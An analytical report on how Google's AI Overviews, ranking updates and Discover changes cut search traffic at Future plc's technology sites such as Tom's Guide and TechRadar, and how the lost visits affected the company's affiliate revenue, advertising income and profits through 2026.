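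Reddit may even have gained. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) compares ordinary Reddit communities with adult ones, whose content does not appear in overviews in the same way, and reports that comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the others. This result measures comments, not visits, so it doesn't show that Reddit received more clicks per search. But Google cites Reddit very often in its overviews, and someone who wants to join a discussion has to open the site.

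### Google's answer

Google rejects the idea that its AI features have greatly reduced traffic to the web as a whole. Writing for the company in August 2025, Reid (2025) said in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* that total clicks from ordinary search results to websites had been "relatively stable year-over-year". She also wrote that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks" (those after which the user does not quickly go back) than a year before. She argued that people were searching more, asking longer questions and seeing more links on each page.

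Reid accepted that some people would stop at the answer to a question such as when the next full moon is, but said that many others still clicked to learn more or buy something. She also said that traffic was shifting from other sites to forums, videos, podcasts and first-hand accounts. She attributed outside reports of dramatic losses to flawed methods, isolated examples, or declines that began before the AI features arrived. Google had already responded similarly to a Pew study, which it said used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land.

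Google published no figures with these claims. Search Engine Roundtable pointed out that Google provided no chart or Search Console data, and that a comparison with the previous year started after overviews had launched in the United States. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* noted that Google had not disclosed how many queries lead to a click. The data Google now gives site owners about their links in AI features can't show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without an overview. Google could measure this by hiding overviews from a random sample of users, as Agarwal and Sen did, and could then publish the result.

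The claim about total clicks can be true even if every overview takes clicks away. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* argues that if people search more and total clicks stay level, clicks per search must have fallen. In the experiment, people made an average of 0.52 clicks per search across all searches with overviews switched on and 0.64 with them hidden, a loss of about 19%. To keep total clicks level, people would have to search about 23% more.

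Agarwal and Sen found no sign of such an increase, but their test was imprecise. The unchanged group made roughly 98 searches in two weeks, and people without overviews made about five fewer, with a margin of error of about 17 either way. That range just includes the increase Google would need. Two weeks may also be too short for people to change how often they search. The experiment therefore shows that overviews reduce clicks per search, but not whether Google's worldwide total was stable.

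The experiment is a better test of the claim about quality. If overviews mostly removed visits from people who would have left at once, hiding the overviews should have brought those visits back and lowered the average quality of clicks. Search Engine Journal reported no such drop. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, and about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction. Time spent on the site did not differ measurably either.

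About 40% of the clicks in the group without overviews were extra. If those had been twice as likely as the others to end within ten seconds, the group's overall rate would have been about 25% instead of 18%, a difference that a study of this size should have detected. The study could have missed smaller differences, and the researchers did not measure purchases or subscriptions, which matter more to publishers than seconds on a page. But Reid herself defined quality by whether users quickly return to the search results, and by that definition the visits that overviews removed were about as good as the ones that remained.

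### From one search to a whole site

A reasonable estimate is that when an informational search shows an AI Overview, websites together lose 30% to 50% of the clicks they would otherwise have received. The best single figure is about 40%, which comes from the randomised experiment and matches Pew's browsing data. The lower end allows for sampling error and the unusual participants. The upper end is close to the loss Agarwal and Sen found for overviews at the top of the page, and to the loss for the first-ranked result. The range excludes Law's 58% because that figure covers only the first-ranked result and depends heavily on the comparison terms. All of this evidence is American, and the experiment predates the links Google added to its overviews later in 2026.

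A site can't apply this percentage to its total readership. It has to multiply the loss by the share of its visits that come from affected searches:

loss of visits = share of visits from Google search × share of those from searches that now show an overview × loss per affected search

Suppose that 60% of a site's visits used to come from Google search, and half of those came from searches that now show an overview. If those searches now send 40% fewer visits, the site loses 12% of its total. A site that got 90% of its visits from search, with 80% of those from searches that now show an overview, would lose about 29%. The calculation leaves out readers who type the site's address, follow a newsletter or come from Google Discover, the feed of recommended articles in Google's mobile apps.

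The share of searches that show an AI Overview can change quickly. Ahrefs checked Google's American results for the names of 100 large brands every week from July to September 2026, and the number with an AI Overview rose from five to 63. Ahrefs did not measure clicks, and people looking for a brand's own website may click as before. But a publisher that calculated its exposure in June would have had an outdated figure by October.

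The number of searches can also change. Shi and colleagues found that households made fewer conventional searches 20 to 30 weeks after they started using ChatGPT, a drop equal to about 39% of their earlier average. The households chose when to start, so ChatGPT may not have caused all of the fall. When OpenAI gave its search feature to people who were already using ChatGPT without an account, the researchers detected no overall change in their conventional searching. Still, when someone searches in a chatbot instead of Google, a publisher loses the chance of a click, and that loss doesn't show up in studies of clicks per Google search.

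*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google made a major change to its ranking system in August 2024, three months after AI Overviews launched in the United States, and that this change alone could have affected search traffic. In the same period, news publishers also lost direct visits, which don't come through a search engine.

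## The fall in readers at Tom's Guide, TechRadar and Future's other technology sites

Future publishes audience figures for the whole company, but not for each site. The site figures in news reports are estimates by outside companies, which count different things in different countries.

Press Gazette's figures for Tom's Guide and TechRadar come from Ipsos iris, a British measurement service that the industry body UKOM endorses. Ipsos iris estimates a site's monthly audience, meaning how many different people aged 15 or over in the UK used the site on a computer, phone or tablet that month.

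Digiday's *Future starts to sharpen its AI search visibility playbook* quoted unique visitor figures from Similarweb, which estimates traffic to websites around the world. Digiday did not say which countries the figures cover, but the count for Tom's Guide is more than eight times the Ipsos count, so it must cover much more than Britain.

*The Internet's Most-Read Tech Publications Have Lost 58% of Their Google Traffic* (Halevi, 2026) uses Ahrefs' estimates of monthly visits from Google's ordinary search results in the United States. Halevi co-founded the marketing agency Growtika.

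Future itself counts sessions, or visits, so one person can be counted many times. Future plc's *Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) gives the monthly average for the year to September 2025, and Future plc's *2026 Half Year Results* (2026) covers the following six months.

In the table, an asterisk marks a figure worked out from a published number and a percentage change.

| Site | Measure and place | Period | Start | End | Change | Reported by |
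|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Guide | Ipsos iris, people, UK | July 2024 to December 2025 | 3.1m* | 1.97m | −36% | Tobitt |
| Tom's Guide | Ipsos iris, people, UK | July 2024 to August 2026 | 3.1m* | 1.4m* | −55% | Tobitt |
| TechRadar | Ipsos iris, people, UK | July 2024 to December 2025 | 3.9m* | 3.74m | −5% | Tobitt |
| Tom's Guide | Similarweb, unique visitors, country not stated | December 2024 to December 2025 | 25.7m* | 16.7m | −35% | Digiday |
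| TechRadar | Similarweb, unique visitors, country not stated | December 2024 to December 2025 | 20.6m* | 12.8m | −38% | Digiday |
| Tom's Guide | Ahrefs, search visits, US | July 2024 to January 2026 | 16.0m | 8.0m | −50% | Halevi |
| TechRadar | Ahrefs, search visits, US | July 2024 to January 2026 | 15.6m | 4.0m | −74% | Halevi |
| All Future sites | Sessions per month, all countries | Year to September 2024, then 2025 | 352m* | 317m | −10% | Future plc |
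| All Future sites | Sessions per month, all countries | Six months to March 2025, then 2026 | 328m | 278m | −15% | Future plc |

### What the 55% figure covers

The 55% figure shows that far fewer people in Britain were using Tom's Guide in August 2026 than in July 2024. July 2024 is a sensible starting month because it was the last full month before Google launched AI Overviews in the UK, and comparing two summer months avoids most seasonal effects.

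However, the figure covers readers from every source, so it can't show how many of the 1.7 million lost readers used to come from Google. It also doesn't cover American readers or measure how many articles people read. Google's August 2024 ranking update began on the day AI Overviews reached Britain, so a comparison that starts in July can't separate their effects.

The decline also sped up. Tom's Guide lost about 2.6% of its UK audience a month up to December 2025 and about 4.3% a month after that. Christmas shopping may have raised the December figure and exaggerated the change, but Tobitt's chart shows both Tom's Guide and TechRadar falling more steeply in 2026.

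### Why the TechRadar figures disagree

Ipsos and Similarweb found similar falls for Tom's Guide, but for TechRadar Ipsos found a 5% fall and Similarweb found a 38% fall. The different periods don't explain the difference, because the Ipsos comparison is five months longer and should show the bigger fall unless TechRadar gained British readers in late 2024.

The most likely explanation is that TechRadar lost readers mainly outside Britain. In Halevi's data, its American search visits fell by 64% between December 2024 and December 2025, the same months that Similarweb compared. If about 3.9 million of TechRadar's 20.6 million visitors in December 2024 were British, its audience elsewhere fell by about 46% over the year. This calculation is rough because it mixes two companies' methods, and either company could be wrong about TechRadar.

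AI Overviews alone can't easily explain why the two sites fared differently in Britain and the United States. In Britain, Tom's Guide lost more than a third of its audience while TechRadar lost almost none. In the United States, TechRadar lost 64% of its search visits and Tom's Guide lost 46%. Google showed AI Overviews in both countries throughout 2025, and the two sites publish similar kinds of article, so the summaries should have hurt the same site more in both countries. A site's position in Google's rankings, however, can differ from country to country. The comparison is imperfect because the British figures include readers who didn't come from search.

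### A peak in the summer of 2024

Halevi's headline figure of 58% exaggerates the decline. He added up the best month of each of ten technology sites, which gave 112 million visits, and compared that with 47 million in January 2026. But those best months ranged from February 2024 to July 2025, so the sites never had 112 million visits in a single month. According to his monthly figures, their combined visits peaked at 93 million in May 2024 and had fallen 50% by January 2026. The fall from February 2024, the first month in the data, was 40%.

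The starting month matters even more for Tom's Guide. Its American search visits rose from 8.6 million in February 2024 to 16.0 million in July, then fell to 8.0 million by January 2026, which was 50% below the peak but only 7% below February 2024. TechRadar's visits also doubled between February and July 2024, but by January 2026 they were 48% below their February 2024 level.

Google probably ranked the two sites higher after a large update in March and April 2024, or Ahrefs may have changed its estimates, since Americans' interest in gadgets is unlikely to have doubled between February and July. If the sites rose in Britain too, the July 2024 starting point for the 55% figure was unusually high. The Ipsos figures can't be used to check this because Press Gazette's chart starts in July 2024, according to its source line.

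Halevi's table shows that most of the fall at Future's sites came before mid-2025, although he wrote that most of the damage came after that, when AI Overviews were spreading to more kinds of query. By June 2025, TechRadar had already seen 79% of its total loss and Tom's Guide 74%. Tom's Guide received at least 14 million visits in every month from May to December 2024, so the American launch of AI Overviews had no obvious immediate effect on it. TechRadar's monthly visits fell fastest between November 2024 and April 2025, from 15.3 million to 8.1 million.

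Ahrefs estimates these visits from a site's position in the results for many search terms, how often people search for those terms, and how often people usually click at each position. The estimate drops when a site ranks lower, but it may miss clicks lost to an AI Overview if the site's position stays the same. Halevi's figures are therefore stronger evidence of lower rankings than of clicks lost to AI Overviews.

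Several editors objected that only publications know their real traffic. In March 2026 Halevi added a note accepting this and explaining that the estimates leave out direct visits, newsletters, apps and social media. Halevi also acknowledged that traffic curves can't prove a cause. Growtika's business is another reason for caution, because the company sells advice on appearing in AI answers and benefits when companies worry about ordinary search.

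In his data, HowToGeek, which mostly published step-by-step guides, fits the AI Overviews explanation well. It declined gradually from mid-2024 and had lost 85% of its search visits by January 2026. Digital Trends fits poorly because it lost 27% in April 2024, the month before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States.

### Reconciling Future's own figures

Ponsford (2026) reported in *Future share price plummets after warning Google traffic loss has worsened* that Google's changes had cut Future's online audience by 20% in the six months to March 2026. He called this a sharp acceleration from the previous year's 10% fall in sessions. In May, however, Future reported that sessions had fallen by 15% and its total digital audience by 9%.

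The 20% probably covers only readers who came through Google. Future plc's written warning, *Pre-close trading update* (2026), described the shifts in its Google search audience as "more pronounced than anticipated" but gave no percentage. PPC Land (2026) reported that Sharjeel Suleman, the finance chief, told analysts in May that audiences from Google Search and Google Discover were each down about 20%. Total sessions fell by only 15%, so readership from other sources, such as email and direct visits, must have declined less.

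The decline accelerated less sharply than a jump from 10% to 20% suggests. The 10% was an average for the year to September 2025, and Future plc put the fall in the second half of that year at 16%. Future averaged 317 million sessions per month over the whole year and 328 million in the first half, which implies a first-half fall of about 4%. Sessions therefore fell by about 4%, 16% and 15% over three half-years, each compared with the same months a year earlier. The sharp change came around April 2025, and the decline then continued at about the same rate.

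The 9% is the least useful of these figures. Future calculated it by adding 278 million sessions to 247 million "off-platform users", who read or follow its titles elsewhere. Future plc's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025) shows that 223 million of the 250 million off-platform users that year were on social media. The total therefore mixes visits with people, and the steady social media following hides part of the drop in website visits.

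According to Quartr's *Future (FUTR) H1 2026 TU earnings summary* (2026), Future told investors on 31 March that sessions would fall by around 20% in the six months to September. That would take them from about 306 million per month to about 245 million.

Press Gazette reported that sessions at Future's women's and wealth titles grew in the 2025 financial year. In the Similarweb data, unique visitors to its fashion site Who What Wear rose by 63% in the year to December 2025, while both technology sites lost more than a third of theirs.

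### How much AI Overviews could explain

Suleman told investors in December 2025 that Google Search supplied 27% of Future's sessions, or about 86 million a month, and that AI Overviews appeared on about half of the search terms the company tracks. A rough estimate of the lost visits assumes that half of Future's search visits used to come from searches that now show an overview, and that those searches now send 40% fewer visits, as in the experiment described earlier. On those assumptions, Future would have had about 107 million search visits a month without AI Overviews, or 21 million more.

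Total sessions fell by about 35 million per month in the 2025 financial year, so AI Overviews could account for as much as 60% of that drop. This is probably an upper estimate, because Future must have lost some of the 21 million sessions before the year began. The timing gives some support to the link with AI Overviews. Suleman said that they had spread rapidly over the previous six months, and Future lost more sessions in the second half of the financial year.

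The 55% fall at Tom's Guide is too large for AI Overviews alone to explain. Simon Collis, who runs audience development at Future, told Digiday that some of Future's sites get 70% of their traffic from Google Search and others get 80% from Discover, but he didn't name them. In May 2026, Li Ying sorted Future's brands by how much they relied on Google, also without naming them (Tobitt, 2026, *Future reveals it is still heavily reliant on Google*).

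| Share of visits that came from search | Share of those searches now showing an overview | Clicks lost per affected search | Loss of all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 40% | 14% |
| 70% | 100% | 40% | 28% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Even the last case, which impossibly assumes that every reader came from search and every search showed an overview, gives a drop of less than 55%. A monthly audience should also fall by less than visits do, because someone who skips one visit out of three still counts as a reader. If the first row is about right, AI Overviews account for roughly a quarter of the fall. The effect could be larger on British phones than in the click studies, but it is probably not large enough to explain the whole fall.

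### Ranking changes

Future has blamed Google's rankings as well as its AI summaries. Quartr's summary of the March call lists both changes to Google's algorithm and zero-click searches. Li Ying said on the call that ordinary results now appeared further down the page, and Suleman had told investors before then about "lower page visibility of our buying guides". An AI Overview can push a link down, but so can adverts, product listings or a lower ranking.

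Google released broad ranking updates in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, matching the months in which TechRadar's estimated American search traffic almost halved. The updates are also more consistent than AI Overviews with how differently the site fared in Britain and the United States. Reddit may have benefited, as Halevi found anonymous Reddit posts among the top three results for searches such as "best wireless earbuds under $200", which buying guides used to dominate.

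Google's policy on site reputation abuse is a less likely cause. Under the policy, Google penalises established sites that host other companies' pages to help those pages rank higher, commonly voucher pages on news sites. Google introduced the policy in March 2024 and tightened it that November, just before TechRadar's steep fall. But the policy should have hurt vouchers first, and Future's income from them grew by 12% in the year to September 2025.

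A ranking update mostly moves visits from one site to another, so it can't easily explain a loss that most publishers share. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, reported a study of eight publishers by the Association of Online Publishers, a British trade body, which projected that this traffic would halve by the third quarter of 2027. A fall that broad suggests a cause that takes clicks from all of them, as AI Overviews do, although forums and video sites could also be gaining visits at the publishers' expense.

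### Google Discover

Suleman said that Future's audience from Google Discover had fallen by about as much as its audience from search. Discover readers haven't searched for anything, so their numbers should have held up if AI Overviews in the search results had been the only problem.

Ponsford attributed part of Future's decline to changes in Google Discover that favoured posts from YouTube and X over publishers' articles. Columbia Journalism Review reported that Google had also begun to put AI summaries in the feed.

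Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*, reported that by June 2026 Google was replacing some publishers' links with AI-written posts that combined related stories. Nicola Agius, who oversees search and Discover at the British newspaper publisher Reach, found one that drew on 14 publishers' coverage of Jennifer Lopez at an Ariana Grande concert. Agius could click through to only one of them, People magazine, although the publishers had covered the story from several angles.

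These summaries could replace visits in the same way as AI Overviews. But Google was still showing the combined posts only occasionally in June 2026, so they can't explain Future's losses up to March. The earlier shift towards YouTube and X explains those losses better. Discover may matter a lot to Future, since some of its sites get most of their traffic from the feed. According to PPC Land, the company had previously assumed that audiences from Search or Discover would stabilise.

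### Chatbots, gadget sales and the January job cuts

Some readers now ask a chatbot which laptop to buy. Suleman told investors that AI-driven search was growing quickly but had not reduced the use of Google Search. Even if that is true of searching overall, people could still be moving their product questions to chatbots. The household study described earlier found that people searched less after they started using ChatGPT. Digiday cited research that placed TechRadar among the sources ChatGPT and Claude cite most often, so the chatbots may be answering some people from TechRadar's articles without sending them to the site. Nobody has published an estimate of how many readers Future has lost this way.

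Suleman said that consumer confidence was lower in 2025 and that shoppers were making fewer expensive purchases. If weak demand for gadgets had been the main problem, both technology sites should have lost many British readers, but TechRadar's UK audience had fallen by only 5% by December. The phone market weakened further in 2026, which may help to explain why both sites then lost readers faster.

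The job cuts could also have reduced readership. Future's January cuts fell mainly on Tom's Guide and TechRadar, and sites with fewer writers generally publish less and update their reviews less often. This gives readers fewer reasons to visit, and Google may rank the ageing pages lower. Tom's Guide had already lost 36% of its UK audience by December 2025, before the January cuts, but they may explain part of the later drop from 1.97 million to about 1.4 million by August. The October cuts came too late to affect the 55% figure.

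## How lost visits reduced Future's revenue and profit

Future's revenue fell 8% from a year earlier to £349.1 million in the six months to March 2026, and its profit before tax fell 67% to £18.4 million. Lost search visits contributed to both falls but don't fully explain either. Future also sells magazines and runs an insurance comparison site, and its websites earn some of their money in ways that don't depend on visitor numbers.

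### What a visit earns

A visit to a technology site can earn money in two ways. One is programmatic advertising, in which software sells the ad space each time a page loads, usually to the highest bidder. The publisher gets a small sum for each view, so this income rises and falls with the number of pages people open. The other is affiliate revenue, the commission on purchases that readers make through the site's links. Future reports this as e-commerce revenue, which also includes commission from voucher codes.

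Direct advertising depends less on visits. Future's sales staff sell campaigns to advertisers, often across newsletters, video and social media as well as websites. Campaigns may be harder to sell on a site with fewer readers, but the income doesn't drop automatically when a reader stays on Google.

For a single page, the monthly income from search is:

income = searches × click-through rate × (ad income per visit + purchase rate × order value × commission)

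Here "searches" means only searches that show a link to the page. The purchase rate is the share of visits that lead to a sale, and the commission is the publisher's share of the price.

Suppose a link to a laptop review appears in 200,000 searches a month. If 5% of those appearances end in a click, the page gets 10,000 visits. Each visit brings in 4p from programmatic advertising. One visitor in 100 buys a laptop for £400, and the shop pays 4% commission, an average of 16p per visit. The page therefore earns 20p per visit, or £2,000 a month.

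If an AI Overview then removes 40% of the clicks, the page gets 6,000 visits and earns £1,200, assuming the lost visitors were as likely to buy as those who still came. If none of the missing 4,000 would have bought anything, the page would keep all £1,600 of its commission and lose only £160 of advertising, or 8% of its income. If Google is right that the remaining clicks are worth more, the loss would be closer to 8% than to 40%.

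Future's website sessions fell by 15% in the six months to March 2026, while the company reported a 24% fall in affiliate revenue, excluding the effects of exchange rates, acquisitions and closures. Commission from vouchers fell by only 6%, so commission from reviews and buying guides must have fallen by more than 24%. If the lost visitors had rarely bought anything, affiliate revenue would have fallen by less than sessions did.

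The most likely explanation is that Future lost visits to its buying guides faster than visits to its other pages. The company had already complained that the guides were less visible in Google's results. Weak demand for gadgets probably contributed too, because visitors buy less often and spend less per order. Programmatic advertising fell by 19% in the UK and 16% in the US, much closer to the fall in sessions.

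### Which revenue Future lost

The table shows where the lost revenue came from, in millions of pounds. The last column gives the organic change, which excludes the effects of exchange rates, acquisitions and closures.

| Source | Six months to March 2025 | Six months to March 2026 | Change | Organic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliate revenue | 44.5 | 32.3 | −12.2 | −24% |
| Consumer digital advertising | 71.3 | 69.5 | −1.8 | −3% |
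| Other media | 12.8 | 14.1 | +1.3 | +10% |
| Magazines | 127.4 | 119.3 | −8.1 | −4% |
| Go.Compare | 95.3 | 89.8 | −5.5 | −6% |
| Business publishing | 27.1 | 24.1 | −3.0 | −7% |
| Total | 378.4 | 349.1 | −29.3 | −6% |

Affiliate revenue had supplied only 12% of Future's income a year earlier, but it accounted for 42% of the fall. Total digital advertising revenue was almost stable because direct advertising grew by 8% while programmatic advertising shrank. Future did not report the two amounts separately, but they can be estimated. Programmatic advertising and affiliate revenue together made up 16% of group revenue, or about £56 million. Subtracting the £32.3 million of affiliate revenue leaves about £24 million for programmatic advertising. The rest of digital advertising revenue, about £46 million, was direct. These estimates agree with Future plc's *Future Announces Half Year Results*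 (2026), which described direct advertising as double the size of programmatic.

Li Ying also divided the company's brands into four categories by how they reach their readers. "Destination brands" attract people through several channels and earn most of their money from direct advertising. "Brands in transition" have begun to find readers outside Google but still rely on it as a major source of visits. "Non-diversified brands" get most of their audience and revenue through Google. Future runs its "portfolio brands" to generate cash for growth in the rest of the company.

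Multiplying each category's share of revenue by its rate of growth gives its approximate contribution to the group's overall change, in percentage points.

| Category | Share of group revenue | Growth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination brands | 9% | +5% | +0.45 |
| Brands in transition | 45% | −5% | −2.25 |
| Non-diversified brands | 15% | −18% | −2.70 |
| Portfolio brands | 31% | −7% | −2.17 |
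| Total | 100% | | −6.67 |

The total is close to the 6% organic decline that Future reported. It is unlikely to match exactly because Future rounded the percentages and calculated the destination brands' growth on a different basis. Future probably counted Sheerluxe, which it bought in January 2026, as though it had owned the brand throughout.

The brands that depend most on Google shrank fastest, and they caused about 40% of the decline despite making up only 15% of revenue. This is what one would expect if search was the main problem, but the evidence is weakened because Li Ying drew up the categories when he already knew how each brand had performed. He also named none of the non-diversified brands, so outsiders cannot check whether Tom's Guide and TechRadar are among them.

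Tobitt added the two Google-reliant categories together and reported that at least 60% of Future's revenue came from brands for which Google was a major source of traffic. That total is accurate, but it includes Go.Compare, which Li Ying counted as a brand in transition and which alone brings in 26% of group revenue. Future's Google-reliant publishing brands therefore supply about 34%, so the publishing business is less exposed than the total suggests.

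### Why profit fell faster than revenue

Future's preferred measure of profit is adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, excluding items the company treats as exceptional. Depreciation and amortisation spread the cost of long-lasting assets over several years. Adjusted EBITDA gives a better idea of trading than profit before tax, but it leaves out some real costs, such as redundancy payments in a restructuring.

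Profit before tax fell by 67%, or £38.2 million, while adjusted EBITDA fell by £26.5 million. Most of the £11.7 million difference came from the cost of buying and integrating companies, which rose by £8.1 million, mainly because of Sheerluxe. Restructuring and other exceptional costs rose by £3.6 million and interest by £1.8 million, while some smaller costs fell. Lost visits contributed to the Sheerluxe costs only indirectly, because Future wanted a brand that relied less on Google.

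The table compares changes in revenue and adjusted EBITDA since the 2024 financial year, which ended in September 2024. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Future plc's *2025 FULL YEAR RESULTS* (2025), and the full-year figures for 2026 come from Business Quarter's *Future agrees $74m B2B division sale* (2026). Second-half figures are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures. Changes are in millions of pounds and are measured from the same period a year earlier. The margin is adjusted EBITDA as a share of revenue.

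| Period | Change in revenue | Change in adjusted EBITDA | Margin before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2025 | −49.0 | −15.7 | 30%, 30% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | −29.3 | −26.5 | 29%, 24% |
| April to September 2026 | +0.5 | −16.8 | 31%, 27% |
| Year to September 2026 | −28.8 | −43.3 | 30%, 25% |

Future's revenue fell from £739.2 million in the 2025 financial year to £710.4 million in 2026, while adjusted EBITDA fell from £223.4 million to £180.1 million. The company lost £1.50 of profit for every pound of revenue it lost, compared with 32p in 2025. In the second half of 2026, revenue was slightly higher than in the same period of 2025, but profit still fell by about 15%.

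Fixed costs explain part of this. Suppose the invented laptop review costs £600 a month to keep up to date. Before the AI Overview, it earned £2,000 a month and made a profit of £1,400. Afterwards, it earns £1,200 and makes a profit of £600. Its revenue has fallen by 40% but its profit has fallen by 57%, because the reviewer still has to test as many laptops for 6,000 readers as for 10,000.

Fixed costs can account for a loss of almost £1 of profit for each £1 of lost revenue, but not for a loss of £1.50. The change in the mix of revenue helps explain the rest. PPC Land reported that Future makes a margin of 80% to 90% on each additional pound of programmatic and affiliate revenue, since neither needs a salesperson. Direct advertising needs sales staff, and often people to make and manage the campaign. If Future lost £10 million of revenue with an 85% margin and gained £10 million with a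 50% margin, its total revenue would be unchanged but its profit would fall by £3.5 million. The 50% is hypothetical, as Future has not published a margin for direct advertising, but profit would also fall with any other figure below 80%.

Revenue from Sheerluxe also makes the fall in group revenue look smaller. Sheerluxe brought in £3.5 million between 21 January and 31 March 2026, and Future estimated that owning the company from the start of October would have added another £4.9 million. At that rate, Sheerluxe probably contributed about £12 million over the year. Without it, Future's revenue would have fallen by about £41 million instead of £29 million. Sheerluxe is profitable, so adjusted EBITDA would also have fallen further.

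While revenue was falling, Future's total spending on employees rose from £107.9 million to £109.9 million in the six months to March 2026, mostly because of the annual pay rise and the addition of Sheerluxe's staff. Future reported a 4% fall in cost of sales and distribution in its commentary, but a note in the same accounts shows cost of sales at £212.0 million in both periods and distribution down by only £0.6 million. If the note is right, these costs hardly fell, even though revenue fell by £29.3 million.

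### Go.Compare and magazines

Future's adjusted EBITDA fell by £26.5 million in the first half of the 2026 financial year. Consumer publishing, the division that includes its websites and magazines, accounted for £17.4 million of the fall, Go.Compare for £7.4 million and business publishing for £1.7 million. Just over a third of the fall therefore came from outside the division that publishes Tom's Guide and TechRadar.

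Go.Compare earns money when people use the site to find insurance. Its car insurance revenue fell by 5% because premiums had come down, fewer drivers were looking for a better deal, and the same period a year earlier had been unusually busy. By the second quarter, car insurance revenue had stopped falling. Revenue from home insurance and other products fell by 8% in what Future called a challenging home market. AI Overviews have no obvious part in either decline.

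Go.Compare's profit fell by more than its revenue, mainly because of what it pays to attract visitors. It pays Google and other search engines each time someone clicks on one of its adverts, and Li Ying told analysts that these costs had risen by a double-digit percentage over the year. Advertisers might be bidding more for paid clicks because AI Overviews have made unpaid ones scarcer, but Future did not say this, and a more competitive insurance market could also have raised prices.

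Magazine revenue fell by £8.1 million, the largest fall after affiliate revenue. Part of the drop arose because Future had published a premium book for the watchmaker Rolex a year earlier. Excluding that book, the organic decline in magazines would have been 1% instead of 4%. Subscriptions held steady, helped by growth at The Week Junior, a children's news magazine. Print has been shrinking since long before AI Overviews. A lost magazine sale reduces profit less than a lost affiliate commission of the same value, because the publisher saves on paper, printing and delivery.

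Affiliate revenue and programmatic advertising both depend on visits. Affiliate revenue fell by 24%, or about £10.7 million. Programmatic advertising fell by about 17%, to £24 million, which implies a loss of about £5 million. At a margin of 80% to 90%, the combined loss of nearly £16 million would have reduced profit by £12 million to £14 million. That is about half of the total fall in adjusted EBITDA, and most of the fall in consumer publishing.

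Lost search visits probably caused less than half of the fall in adjusted EBITDA, because weak demand for gadgets also reduced affiliate revenue and Future lost readers from Google Discover. AI Overviews account for an even smaller share, since they could explain at most about 60% of the sessions Future lost in the 2025 financial year, according to the rough estimate given earlier. If the same was true in the following six months, they cost the company up to £8 million, or about 30% of that fall.

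This estimate leaves out any effect on direct advertising. PPC Land argued that the indirect damage was larger than the direct damage, because a brand whose traffic has collapsed can't easily sell campaigns to advertisers. That may be true of individual sites, but direct advertising was growing across the company as a whole, with growth reaching 22% in the US in the second quarter.

### The December forecast and the March warning

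In December 2025, four months before Future issued a profit warning, its managers argued that investors were overstating the risk from AI. They said that Google Search accounted for only 27% of sessions, and Suleman thought AI-driven search was not replacing it. RTTNews (2025) reported that the company expected organic revenue to grow in the 2026 financial year and its adjusted EBITDA margin to stay at around 30%. The shares had closed at 599.5p the day before the results.

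In InPublishing's *Future releases trading update* (2026), which covers the first four months of the financial year to 31 January, Li Ying said Future was on track to meet expectations for the year. On 31 March, the company warned that it would miss them. It expected organic revenue to fall by a low to mid single-digit percentage and the margin to be between 25% and 27%. Its shares fell by 28%.

Before the warning, analysts expected average revenue of £738 million and adjusted EBITDA of £221 million, according to Future plc. By the half-year results in May, those averages had fallen to £710 million and £183 million, which turned out to be nearly right. The profit forecast fell by £38 million and the revenue forecast by £28 million, which suggests that analysts expected Future to lose its most profitable revenue.

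In the half-year report, Li Ying said the disruption was "only impacting 16% of the Group's revenue". That share understates the risk to profit, because this revenue earns unusually high margins. If it fell by a tenth, group revenue would fall by only 1.6%, but adjusted EBITDA would fall by 5% or 6%.

The December forecast also assumed that readership from Google would stabilise, which Future no longer expected by May. The warning is therefore good evidence that management had underestimated Future's dependence on Google. It is less clear that management had underestimated AI in particular, because Future blamed changes to Google's rankings as well as searches that ended without a click.

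Future's shares rose by 11% after the half-year results, Tobitt reported. Alliance News' *Future holds guidance as interim earnings fall on hit to advertising* (2026) reported that the company had kept to its recently lowered forecast. Even after the rise, the company's market value was only about £280 million. According to FTSE Russell (2026), the shares stood at £2.89 on 23 June, less than half their price before the December results. They had fallen by 60.7% in a year, and a weak stock market can't explain the fall, because the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British companies, rose over the same period.

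### The £231.1 million loss

Future reported its full-year results on 3 December 2026, two months after telling staff about the October job cuts. Business Quarter reported that the company had made a pre-tax loss of £231.1 million, compared with a profit of £91.9 million in 2025. Organic revenue from consumer publishing fell by 5%, again partly because of lower programmatic advertising and affiliate revenue, while business publishing recovered to about the previous year's level.

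Most of the £323.0 million difference between the two years' results came from a £264.7 million impairment of goodwill. An impairment is a write-down of an asset that is now judged to be worth less than its recorded value. Goodwill is the part of the price paid for a company that exceeds the value of its identifiable assets, such as brands and subscriber lists. Future grew by buying other publishers and had £1,031.8 million of goodwill in March 2026, so the write-down removed about a quarter of it.

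To test whether goodwill is still worth its recorded value, a company forecasts the cash that each part of its business will produce and estimates what that cash is worth today. If the estimate is lower than the recorded value, the company has to write off the difference. Future ran this test in March 2026 because programmatic and affiliate revenue had fallen, and it did not need to write anything off. But it disclosed that the margin of safety for consumer publishing would disappear if the estimated value fell by 10%, or if the assumed long-term growth rate changed from 1% a year to a decline of 0.5%. By the end of the year, Future had lowered its revenue forecasts for both consumer and business publishing, and the margin had disappeared.

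Recording an impairment does not use any cash. Future had already paid the money to the former owners of the businesses it acquired, in some cases years before AI Overviews existed, and the write-down partly reflects that it would not pay those prices now. The £264.7 million therefore does not measure the cost of AI Overviews, and Future could not otherwise have spent it on salaries. Without the impairment, Future would have made a pre-tax profit of £33.6 million. Without the much smaller write-downs of £15.2 million in 2025, that year's profit would have been £107.1 million, so underlying profit still fell by about 69%.

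Future was also still generating enough cash to pay its staff without cutting jobs. Net free cash flow, roughly the money left after running costs, tax, interest and investment, rose 22% to £126.5 million. Lower tax payments helped, at least in the first half, when they fell from £29.7 million to £13.5 million. The company spent £53.2 million during the year buying back its own shares, although it has since paused the programme.

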